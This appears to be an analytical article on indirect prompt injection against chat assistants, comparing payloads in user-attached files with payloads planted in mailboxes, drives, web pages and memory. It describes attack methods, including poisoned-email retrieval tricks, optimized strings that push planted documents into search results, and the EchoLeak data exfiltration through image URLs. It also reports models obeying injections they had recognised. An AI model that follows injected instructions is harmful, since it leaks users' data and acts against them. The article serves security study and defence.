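# Inline and pre-positioned prompt injection: how the delivery channel changes attacks on chat assistants that read attachments

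## How a chat assistant takes in attachments and outside data

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a large language model, by hiding instructions in a document, email or web page. When the assistant reads that content for a user, the hidden instructions (the payload) change what it does. The payload may arrive inline, in a file the user attaches to a message, or it may be pre-positioned in a mailbox, shared drive, web page or database, where it stays until the assistant retrieves it. The two channels can put the attacker's text in different parts of the model's input. Which part depends on engineering choices, such as how an application converts a PDF and what it does with a mail server's reply.

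### Context, message roles and the tool loop

A language model processes tokens, which are words, parts of words or pieces of an image. Its context is all the tokens it receives when it produces its next output. A file on a laptop or an email on a server has no effect on the model until a program copies its contents into the context. The context has limited space, so when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows it, the application cuts the history, keeping the newest and most relevant parts.

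The context has the form of a conversation. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, the input is a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. User messages hold what the person typed, assistant messages hold the model's own output, and tool messages hold the output of a program. The distinction between system and developer messages hardly matters for attachments, so the two can be treated as one, which leaves four roles: system, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI also defines the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so the user did not always write the text that appears under it.

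An application's developers decide which message role a PDF's text gets, so someone who plants a sentence in the PDF can't choose it. Roles matter because companies train models to rank instructions by role, an approach researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions in a tool message have no authority of their own, and neither does quoted or untrusted text in a user message. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow its rules.

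A tool is a program that the application runs when the model asks for it, for instance a web search, a mail client or a Python interpreter. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. The context starts out with the system prompt, which describes the available tools.
2. The user makes a request, and the application appends it to the context.
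3. The application sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call.
4. If the model returned a tool call, the application runs the tool, which contacts the outside service.
5. The application appends the tool's reply, the tool result, to the context and goes back to step 3.

One request can take many rounds of tool calls, and the loop doesn't by itself require a person to look at what the tools return. OpenAI notes that users see messages to and from tools only in some cases, and that some calls have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

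### Three routes for one PDF

If a user attaches a 40-page supplier contract and asks for a summary, the contract's text comes to 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, based on Anthropic's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page.

The most direct route is to put the file's contents into the user's own message. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this when a developer sends a PDF through their programming interfaces (APIs). The sample request in OpenAI's *File inputs* (as of 18 November 2026) is a single message with the role user, which contains the file and the typed request to summarize it. Anthropic's *PDF support* (as of 8 November 2026) also puts a document block and a text block in one user message. Both companies convert each page to an image and give the model the image along with the page's text. Anthropic advises developers to place the PDF before the typed text.

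Sending both versions matters for hidden text. A person will not notice white letters on a white background, but text extraction generally ignores colour and includes them with the rest of the text. Job applicants have used this trick on résumés to sway the AI systems that rate them. Other file types lose more content when they are processed. OpenAI's interface takes only the text from Word and PowerPoint files. For spreadsheets, it takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary.

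Both companies also let the developer supply a URL instead of the file. The contents then come from somebody else's server but still appear under the user role.

Applications that deal with large collections of documents usually search them instead. With the tool in OpenAI's *File search* (April 2026), the developer uploads files to a store. The model issues a search call, and the tool searches the files by keyword and by meaning and returns what it finds. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a guide to an older interface scheduled for shutdown on 26 August 2026, explains how the files are prepared. OpenAI's software cuts each document into chunks and stores an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By default, it made chunks 800 tokens long, overlapped neighbouring chunks by 400 tokens, and added at most 20 chunks to the context. Twenty chunks hold at most 16,000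 tokens, a small part of the contract, so a clause reaches the model only if the search ranks its chunk high enough. Because of the overlap, any passage of up to 400 tokens stays whole in at least one chunk, so chunking alone would not break up a short payload.

These passages come back as the reply to a tool call. OpenAI's search guide does not specify their message role, but under the *Model Spec* a tool's response goes into a new message with the tool role. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *File_search with max num results*, a contributor also describes the top chunks coming back as a tool result.

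The application can also give the file to a program and have the model work on it by writing code. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a help article on the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, ChatGPT passes spreadsheets to Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python. The tool can also open any other type of file, including a PDF. It runs the model's code and returns the output as a tool result. If the script prints only the number of pages, nothing else from the contract enters the context, but if it prints the full text, the payload enters too.

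A single product can combine these routes, even for one upload. According to the same help article, as it stood on 25 June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise placed up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text alongside the prompt and also sent all of the text to a private search index. For a single document over the limit, the first 110,000 tokens went in with the user's message and the rest was available only through search, so a sentence near the end of a very long contract would enter only if a search returned it. With several files over the limit, ChatGPT divided 55,000 tokens evenly among them and another 55,000 in proportion to the text remaining in each. OpenAI warned that these details could change without notice. The article does not state which role each portion gets, though OpenAI's developer documentation suggests user for the pasted text and tool for the search results.

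OpenAI says in *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* (27 November 2026) that it handles files saved to a project, or to a custom GPT as its "knowledge", differently from files attached directly to a chat. Images inside the saved files may not reach the model.

Role names also differ between companies. Anthropic's interface has no tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, as of 14 November 2026, the developer returns a tool's output in a message with the role user, inside a block of the type tool_result. In the April 2026 edition of that page, Anthropic contrasted this with interfaces that have a special role for tools. A tool_result block can contain a document, so an attached contract and the same contract fetched by a developer's tool both sit in user messages. Only the tool_result block marks the fetched copy as a tool result, which makes the block Claude's nearest equivalent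 of the tool role.

### An email read through a connector

A connector links the assistant to the user's account on another service, such as a mailbox or a cloud drive. ChatGPT's Company Knowledge feature, for example, draws on connected apps. OpenAI lists both search and writes among the capabilities of such apps, so some can change data as well as read it. For some Google Drive sources, an administrator manages the link, and employees do not have to connect anything.

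Suppose a user asks what email came in overnight. The model calls the mail tool, and the connector queries the mail service and returns the messages as structured data. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a tool named get_emails returns an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body for each message. The mail service fills in the identifier and sender, but whoever wrote the email controls all of the subject and body. The application appends the whole result to the context and runs the model again, so the input now includes text written by a stranger. The user did not select this email and may never have opened it.

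A user can also upload the same email as an attachment. ChatGPT accepts saved emails (.eml files), and OpenAI lists .eml among the file types from which its API extracts text when the file is in a user message. The attacker's text is the same as what the connector would have fetched, but it appears under the user role instead of in a tool result.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection means putting text into a model's input that makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. The term dates from 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison popularised it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the command, for example telling a translation bot to abandon the translation and print something else. Indirect prompt injection targets the user through a command placed in third-party material. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect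 form in their 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For* and demonstrated attacks on several models, including GPT-4.

Inline and pre-positioned injection both work because instructions and data share one token sequence. Conventional software can separate the code it executes from the data it processes, but a language model has no such partition. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the application turns trusted instructions, web pages, emails and tool outputs into a single sequence, and the same layers of the network process all of it. Role labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training teaches the model to take account of them, but the architecture does not enforce them.

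Choi and colleagues put the attack in a formula. They write a call to the model as LLM(*I*, *D*), where *I* stands for the instructions and *D* for the data. The data has a trusted part *D*<sub>T</sub>, such as the sender field that the mail service fills in, and an untrusted part *D*<sub>U</sub>, such as the body of the email. The attacker embeds a text *D*<sub>A</sub> in the untrusted part, which they write *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>. The injection succeeds when

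LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>))

The model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions. Choi and colleagues also describe a variant in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as a false sender, and carries out the user's own task using that false information.

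The formula fits the email better than the attached contract. Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker can write to outside resources but cannot change the user's prompt, which they count as part of the instructions. Their split between instructions and data doesn't clearly cover a PDF pasted into the user's message. The PDF is data, and nobody meant it as a command, but it is in the same message as the user's instructions.

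The effect of a successful injection depends on the tools and data the assistant can access. The injection may trigger a tool call the user never wanted, alter records in a connected account, or exfiltrate the victim's data, which means sending it to a place the attacker can read. Choi and colleagues give the example of a malicious email that gets an assistant to forward confidential messages to the attacker.

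Researchers measure prompt injection attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They define that goal and choose the attempts separately for each study, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They counted an attack as successful only if another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged that the response visibly and materially complied with the injected request. Quoting the request, translating it or warning the user about it did not count. On Qwen, 800 attacks (40%) succeeded, and on Gemma, 569 (28%) did. But Gupta and Tembey had deliberately strengthened the set by replacing 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with variants that succeeded. Without these replacements, the rates would be about 37% and 17%.

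Neither the presence of a payload nor the model's recognition of it determines whether an attack succeeds. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 634 turns that contained an injection and that a detector had flagged. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. Gupta and Tembey's own test involved no tool calls. They placed every payload in the user turn, below the user's task and under a line that marked it as external content.

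## What separates inline from pre-positioned delivery

To tell whether a delivery is inline or pre-positioned, it helps to ask who brings the content into the conversation, when the attacker places it, whether a search has to select it, and which message role it arrives under.

| Question | Usual answer for inline | Usual answer for pre-positioned |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the content into the conversation? | The user, by attaching or pasting it | The assistant, by calling a tool |
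| When does the attacker place the payload? | Before the user uploads the file | At any time before the assistant reads the source |
| Must a search select it? | No | Often |
| Which message role does it arrive under? | User | Tool, or the nearest equivalent |

The attacker acts in advance on both channels, but a file is fixed once uploaded, whereas the owner of a web page can edit it until the assistant fetches it. *Conartist* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents that operate computers, lists several places where an attacker can leave a payload for the victim to retrieve later: an email in the victim's inbox, a database record, a web page, a review on a hotel or restaurant listing, and a file in a shared folder.

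A pre-positioned payload often has to come up in a search before it can do anything. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls the harmless-looking document around a payload a carrier, and a carrier that the system never retrieves "a dud". He describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which one long email repeated the instructions under many topic headings so that searches on different subjects would find it. An attacker whose file the user attaches doesn't need this repetition if the whole file fits in the context. Retrieval also doesn't always rank by relevance. If a user asks for the five newest emails, a poisoned one can come back simply because it is recent.

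The message role usually depends on who brought the content in, but developers can make exceptions, for instance by supplying a PDF as a URL in a user message. Retrieved text also doesn't always arrive as a tool result. NCC Group's *Where you inject matters* notes that applications frequently add outside context under the assistant role, and *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of third-party chatbot plugins, covers plugins that allow injections into roles other than user.

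When the answers conflict, the label should depend on who brings the content in, because users generally know whether they attached a file or left the assistant to fetch one. Message roles and search settings are internal details that a vendor can change without telling anyone.

### Borderline cases

Suppose an attacker emails a poisoned invoice, and the recipient downloads the PDF and uploads it to a chat assistant. The delivery is inline because the user supplied the file, no search selected it, and it arrived under the user role. The payload was in a mailbox first, but the assistant never read it there. If the assistant had opened the same attachment through a mail connector, the delivery would have been pre-positioned. The same email can deliver the payload through either channel, and the sender doesn't have to know which one the recipient will use.

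A poisoned file in a folder that the assistant can read is pre-positioned, even if the user asks for the file by name. Naming the file removes the need for a search, but the assistant still fetches the text, and anyone who can write to the folder can change it until then. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly documented attack on Claude's computer-use feature in which a local PDF presented malicious instructions as setup steps and the user asked Claude to follow them. The delivery was pre-positioned if Claude opened the PDF from disk, but it would have been inline if the user had attached the same file for the same task.

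When a user pastes a link, a browsing tool normally fetches the page, so the payload arrives as a tool result, and the page's owner can still alter it after the user has sent the message. This is pre-positioned delivery, even though the assistant didn't search for the page. An API request that supplies a PDF by URL is harder to classify. It counts as inline because the file is part of the user message, but the attacker may still control the file until the vendor's server downloads it.

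Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested a related case, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. This is also pre-positioned delivery, because the user had opened the page but had not put its text into a message.

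A long upload can be hard to classify if the application puts only the first part alongside the prompt and leaves the rest to search, as ChatGPT Enterprise did in June 2026. A payload on the first page is plainly inline. A payload near the end has to rank well in a search to reach the model, and it probably arrives as a tool result. It is still inline because the user brought the file in and the attacker could not change it after the upload. However, someone studying how the model treats that passage should group it with tool results.

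A website can also insert a malicious prompt into text that a visitor copies. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which the visitor pastes such text into ChatGPT, and the payload is submitted as if the visitor had typed it. This delivery is inline, and the model has fewer cues than with an attachment because no file boundary marks where the injected text begins. It is still indirect injection, since the user is the victim. The researchers also mention attackers who persuade people to try a prompt written in another language. That is also inline, but the user does want the model to act on the text.

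A payload saved to the assistant's memory can enter the context many times. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which instructions in a document about Albert Einstein made Copilot finish the summary the user wanted and then ask whether it was helpful. Whether the user answered positively or negatively, Copilot stored a malicious instruction that influenced its responses in later conversations. Chang and colleagues warn that the instruction may then pass for trusted guidance because it comes from the assistant's own memory. The channel label should still describe how the document first entered the context: inline if the user attached it, and pre-positioned if Copilot fetched it. Persistence can go in a separate field, as in McHugh's scheme, instead of being treated as another kind of delivery.

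Some newer assistants volunteer suggestions without being asked for each one. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could steer such assistants through the content it publishes about its own product or service. They compared neutral content with content containing instructions to promote the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the instructions raised the rate at which simulated users approved the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users had delegated a decision to the assistant, but they did not supply the provider's text, so the delivery was pre-positioned.

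### Published vocabularies

Greshake and colleagues divided injection methods into four groups. Passive methods rely on the prompt being retrieved from a source such as a website, a social media post, a code repository or a collection of personal files. Active methods send the prompt to the model, such as in an email that a spam filter or an assistant processes. In user-driven injection, the attacker tricks the user into entering the prompt. Hidden injections avoid notice by using several stages, images or encoding.

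Under the four questions, passive and active methods are both pre-positioned, and user-driven injection is inline. An attached file fits best under user-driven injection, although the examples given for that category are of pasted text. Hidden injection refers to concealment and can occur on either channel. Passive and active methods are hard to distinguish for an assistant with a mail connector, because the attacker actively sends the email but then has to wait until the user asks about it.

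*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) applies the terms "passive" and "active" to attacks on models that write industrial documents such as safety data sheets, but it uses "active" differently from Greshake and colleagues. Its passive payloads were hidden at random places in the source document, while its active payloads stood at the end of the prompt. Over 3,000 trials on five models, active injections succeeded 73.2% of the time and passive ones 57.0%.

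Watson and colleagues supplied the source documents to the prompt as text files, so no assistant had to retrieve anything in either condition. Their result therefore compares two places within the supplied input, rather than email with web pages or inline with pre-positioned delivery. It also averages over very different models, with success rates from 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

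McHugh's component model, from August 2026, splits an attack into seven parts: carrier, delivery vector, concealment, context-break (text that makes the model think a new instruction has begun), privilege escalation, payload and return channel. The delivery vector has only two values, direct and indirect. This follows *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025), which classes PDFs and emails together as document-based indirect injection. One of its examples is academic papers with hidden prompts that ask AI reviewers for a favourable review. Delivery is inline if a human reviewer uploads such a paper to a chatbot, and pre-positioned if a conference's system fetches it. Both count as indirect in McHugh's model.

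The component model can still express the difference, because McHugh adds a field for the medium through which the content arrived. Its sample values include chat, email, web, tool output and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection before the model answers), but none is specifically for attachments. The closest precedent is an entry for malware containing a prompt aimed at AI-assisted analysis, which McHugh labels "indirect / sample ingest". He also distinguishes delivery from whether the text sits in a chat message. In the model, "inline" describes only the return channel and means that the attacker gets the result in the assistant's reply.

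Chang and colleagues' taxonomy, from November 2026, has nine dimensions, each with two categories:

- whether the source is trusted
- whether the attack is split across several payloads
- whether the payload is visible
- whether a reviewer can understand it without decoding
- whether it depends on a condition
- whether it aims to change the assistant's stored state
- whether it is on the user's topic
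- whether it aims to change the assistant's choice of actions or only their content
- whether it aims to leave the user's task intact

Of these, the trust label comes closest to describing the delivery channel, but it depends on the policy of the system under attack. If the policy is to trust only senders inside the organisation, the same email text is trusted from an attacker inside it and untrusted from one outside. An application could likewise label attachments trusted or untrusted. The taxonomy excludes direct user instructions, so a prompt that a user unknowingly pastes as their own request is hard to classify.

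An injection in either channel can be visible or hidden. Chang and colleagues define visibility relative to an inspection view, so an instruction in an HTML comment is hidden in the browser's normal view but visible in the source code. White text in an attached PDF is hidden from someone reading the PDF. A plain sentence in a retrieved email is visible to anyone who opens the email, but hidden if the chosen view is a chat window that doesn't display tool results. A user who attaches a file could have opened it first, whereas one whose assistant searches a mailbox may never see the email.

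Chang and colleagues set two conditions for adding a dimension. It must capture a distinction that the existing dimensions can't fully express, and changing its category must materially affect what a defence has to observe, where it has to intervene or what it assumes. The delivery channel probably meets both. An attached contract and a fetched copy can have the same labels on all nine dimensions, and a filter that reads only tool results would miss the attached one.

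Other studies use "channel" differently. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a channel is a type of content, such as a web page, an email header, a code comment or hidden Unicode characters. That study also has a "file mode", which builds a real file in the relevant format and extracts the text the model would see. The term does not refer to whether a user attached the file.

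The idea of pre-positioned delivery is common under other names. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes payloads placed in a knowledge base "well in advance". The attacker either publishes a web page that the chatbot's search may return or submits a document through a legitimate route, such as a product review or support ticket. Web searches for "inline" and "pre-positioned" together turn up no benchmark or system card that uses the terms as a pair, though a long system card could contain them without appearing in the results. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses the term "indirect prompt injection" and lists "file injection" as a scenario in which the model trails the best results. "File injection" names the carrier but not whether a user attached the file or an agent found it.

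### Is the channel one cause or several?

A sceptic could object that "channel" combines several variables. If attacks through attachments succeed more often than attacks through email, the reason might be the message role, the position of the text in the context, the search step or a better payload, and comparing success rates by channel alone doesn't show which.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put an identical payload either in the output of an attacker-controlled tool or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. They kept the user's task and the attacker's goal the same and tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. Against Gemini-3-Flash, 8.8% of attacks succeeded in tool outputs and 74.6% in descriptions. Against GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% in outputs and 6.8%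 in descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other.

Neither location is an attachment, so the experiment doesn't compare inline with pre-positioned delivery. But it shows that moving a payload can have opposite effects on different models, which makes a general ranking of the two channels doubtful. Testing tool outputs isn't always badly misleading. It understated the higher of a model's two success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but two models accounted for much of that average, and the median was only 1.4 points.

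Payloads can change an attack's success rate even when the delivery mechanism stays the same. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases in which no attack succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna. They had another model rewrite the cases so that the injected instruction depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action. The success rate rose to 17.5%. If a study uses different payloads for attachments and emails, a gap of that size between the channels could come entirely from the wording.

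Attackers and defenders still have to deal with the whole bundle. An attacker can try to get a file into a victim's upload or shared drive, but can't choose the message role separately. Products have an upload button and a set of connectors, each with its own processing and permissions. Defences also apply at particular points. *A Layered Security Framework* notes that a defence that inspects only the user's turn will miss a payload in retrieved material. Sakib and colleagues found that repeating the user's instruction, or marking outside text as untrusted, worked much better against payloads in tool outputs than against payloads in tool descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account stopped most attacks in both places.

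This reply justifies using the channel to describe what an attack requires and where a defence must act, but not claiming that attachments are more or less dangerous because they are attachments. To test that claim, a researcher could give a model the same PDF twice, once in the user's message and once through a tool that always returns the whole file without a search. But the tool result would come after the user's request, while an attached PDF often comes before it, so the researcher would also have to vary the order.

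## What the attacker must arrange, and what the attacker can know

An attack through either channel has to get past four steps. The poisoned content has to reach the victim or a source that the assistant reads (R). The payload then has to enter the context (E), the model has to follow it (F), and the resulting action has to be completed (C). The chance of success is the product

P(success) = P(R) × P(E | R) × P(F | R, E) × P(C | R, E, F)

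The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that the attack passes one step after passing all the earlier ones. Many tests of indirect injection skip the first two steps. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations often put the payload in the "latest email" and have the user ask about that email. This measures what happens after retrieval, but not whether the payload would be retrieved.

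### An example with invented figures

Suppose one attacker sends a poisoned contract to 1,000 people, hoping they will upload it to a chat assistant, and another gets a poisoned email into 1,000 mailboxes that an assistant can search. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | Inline: poisoned contract | Pre-positioned: poisoned email |
|---|---|---|
| Content arrives | 1,000 people | 1,000 mailboxes |
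| Payload enters the context | 5% upload the file and the assistant reads all of it, leaving 50 | 30% have the email retrieved, leaving 300 |
| Model follows it | 40%, leaving 20 | 2%, leaving 6 |
| Action is completed | 20%, leaving 4 | 60%, leaving 3.6 |

The model obeys the contract twenty times as often as the email, but the contract attack succeeds 4 times and the email attack 3.6 times. The totals are close because the email enters the context six times as often and its action goes through three times as often. The email's action could plausibly go through more often because an assistant connected to a mailbox may already have a tool for sending messages, whereas a chat session with no connectors may only be able to print text.

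Small changes would reverse the order or widen the gap. If 15% of people uploaded the contract, the first attacker would have 12 successes. If searches returned only 3% of the emails, the second would have 0.36. Ranking the channels therefore requires the other three factors as well as measured obedience by message role.

Multiplying rates from separate studies is also risky, because the factors aren't independent. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant. About 29,000 of the 208,095 distinct prompts triggered the tool call the attackers wanted, but only about 3,000 did so and also evaded the defences. Attacks that the detectors caught triggered tool calls much more often than attacks they missed. Multiplying the obedience rate across all prompts by a separately measured evasion rate would therefore overestimate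 the attackers' success.

### Getting planted content retrieved

For an attached file, the second factor depends mainly on whether the user uploads it and whether the application reads the part with the payload. Planted content often has to be returned by a search before the assistant can read it. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 queries from each collection, planted one malicious item per query and checked whether the search returned it among the top five results. An item that contained only the attacker's instructions never appeared in the top five.

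The search compares embeddings. If E(q) is the embedding of the user's query and E(p) that of the planted item, the item makes the top five when

sim(E(q), E(p)) > s<sub>5</sub>(q)

where sim is a similarity score between −1 and 1, and s<sub>5</sub>(q) is the score of the fifth-best legitimate document. The attacker can't see the legitimate documents, so the practical aim is to make the left side as large as possible. Putting the user's query in front of the instructions helps, but on one collection it got the item retrieved only about 20% of the time.

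Chang, Bao and colleagues instead used an automated search to find a short string of tokens that raised the score. On seven of the collections, strings of 5 to 10 tokens brought the item into the top five almost every time. On harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically did so more than 80% of the time. The method costs as little as $0.21 per query with OpenAI's embedding model.

The attacker has to choose the query in advance and know, or guess well, which embedding model the system uses. A string built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Strings built with OpenAI's model transferred better, working 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

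Competition from legitimate documents also affects whether an attack succeeds. In the collection of 8.8 million documents, the fifth-best legitimate document scored 0.82 on average when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An attacker should therefore find it easier to target a question that few documents in the mailbox answer. The size of a collection made no clear difference.

Getting a malicious page retrieved doesn't guarantee that the model will follow its instructions. In *SearchInject* (2026), Zhou, Jing and colleagues built web-style pages around 300 scientific queries, using four methods such as stuffing the title with search terms. Depending on the search method, the pages reached the top ten in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases. The researchers then gave 104 retrieved pages to two small models and confirmed no hijacks, although four cases in each test condition remained unresolved.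 By contrast, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted a document telling the model to answer "Yes" to everything, and the attack's success rate was often close to 100% on 11 openly available models.

The two studies used different payloads, models and success criteria, so comparing them can't show why one attack worked and the other failed. Zhou and colleagues also finalized their automated success check only after looking at preliminary labels. But the contrast shows that a high retrieval rate is little help in predicting the next factor.

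A payload can also enter the context when the search does not return it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the memory of AI agents, includes a case in which a search returned 12 stored facts and the memory system then added the past episodes linked to them. The search did not return the poisoned episode, but the system added it because it was linked to a harmless fact in the results.

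### EchoLeak

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the primary account of an attack that dealt with all four steps. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security research group, built it against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searched an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats to answer questions. Aim reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had addressed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

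The first step needed only an email, which anyone outside the organisation could send. For the second step, Ravia explains that the system retrieves an email with a single embedding only for questions close to it in meaning. An attacker could research the target and guess what employees will ask, but Ravia considers the retrieval rate relatively poor. He proposes covering more topics, either with many emails or with one long email that the system splits into chunks. His team chose the long email, with headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence above the repeated instructions.

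The team had considered spreading the chunks across topics more precisely, but that required knowing Copilot's embedding model, whereas the headings required only a general idea of what people ask at work. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't give a retrieval rate, so the second factor is unmeasured here.

The email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information from its context into an image URL. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service that the page was allowed to contact passed the request to the attacker's server.

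In one earlier version of the attack, the victim had to click a link. In another, the victim had to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Each requirement would have lowered the fourth factor. The final version removed both, which is why Aim called the attack zero-click, but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and documents it had fetched to answer the question. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the vulnerability, also reports no exploitation in the wild. EchoLeak therefore shows that an outsider could complete all four steps against a deployed product, but not how often such an attack would succeed.

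### Scale, delay and persistence

An attacker who relies on attachments can easily send the file to more people, but each success still depends on a victim choosing to upload it. McHugh notes that the reach of planted content doesn't depend on the attacker's effort, since one poisoned resource affects everyone whose system takes it in. This is true of a public web page or a company's shared knowledge base, but not of private mailboxes, because the attacker has to get an email into each one.

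An inline payload usually gets its chance soon after the upload. A planted one may wait for months, but it can have many chances. If each question has an independent chance *r* of retrieving it, the chance that at least one of *n* questions does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an invented *r* of 1%, the chance after 100 questions is 63%. Real questions are not independent, since people ask about the same few subjects, so a payload on an unpopular subject may never come up. Waiting is also risky for the attacker because the user may delete the email, or the vendor may improve a filter or replace the model.

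Planted content can return in separate conversations as long as it stays in the source, while an ordinary attachment mostly affects the conversation it was uploaded to. Saving the payload to memory removes much of this difference. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent saved an instruction from an email in its first session, and the instruction was still in the memory supplied before session 20. The agent's software, Letta, always includes that part of its memory, so no later search had to select the instruction. After the first save, the second factor was effectively 1 until someone edited the memory.

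### Knowing the user's task

Someone who sends a file can often influence what the recipient does with it. A contract invites a summary or a check for unusual clauses, and a résumé invites an assessment, so the attacker can write a payload that fits the likely request. The attacker usually doesn't know which assistant the recipient will use or which connectors are active. An attacker who plants an email knows more about where the payload will be, but less about the question that will bring it up. (Participants in the LLMail-Inject competition were better informed, since the organisers disclosed the retrieval set-up and how the defences worked.)

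In *ContextLure* (2026), Han, Sun and colleagues studied an attacker who knows much more. The attacker can read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the assistant but can't change it. The attacker picks a detail from it, such as a failed bank transfer, and plants one message that cites this detail as a reason for an unauthorised action. The assistant can confirm that the transfer failed, so the request looks like a continuation of the user's own business.

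Han and colleagues generated short conversations from customer-service and task datasets and tested the resulting attacks on AgentDojo. With Qwen3.5-27B as the assistant, 33.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 67.4%, but in the main results table that figure is the share of users' tasks that the assistant completed under attack.

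Only part of the improvement came from reading the conversation. In a separate comparison without defences, the standard attack succeeded 24.6% of the time. Rewriting the message to sound urgent or important raised this to 38.0%, and adding details from the conversation raised it to 44.6%. With two of the five defences Han and colleagues tested, adding those details worked slightly worse than rewriting alone. They give no confidence intervals for these rates, so the smaller differences may be noise. An existing attack that imitates the formatting of a chat also came within 1.5 percentage points of ContextLure on AgentDojo without reading the conversation.

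Read access is also a demanding assumption. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it through a malicious plugin or a compromised retrieval system. Such an attacker has already breached the user's privacy and may have other ways to do harm. The experiment used synthetic, text-only conversations, so it doesn't show how useful a real person's chat history would be to an attacker.

### Attacks found outside the laboratory

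The best count of planted instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed it.

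In Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million URLs. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence, because the Censys and Shodan searches targeted pages that already matched the phrases.

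Most of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in code comments, metadata or page text that the site had hidden, for instance by matching its colour to the background. Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible on the rendered page.

They also classified what the instructions seemed intended to do. An instruction could have more than one purpose.

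| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Override the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

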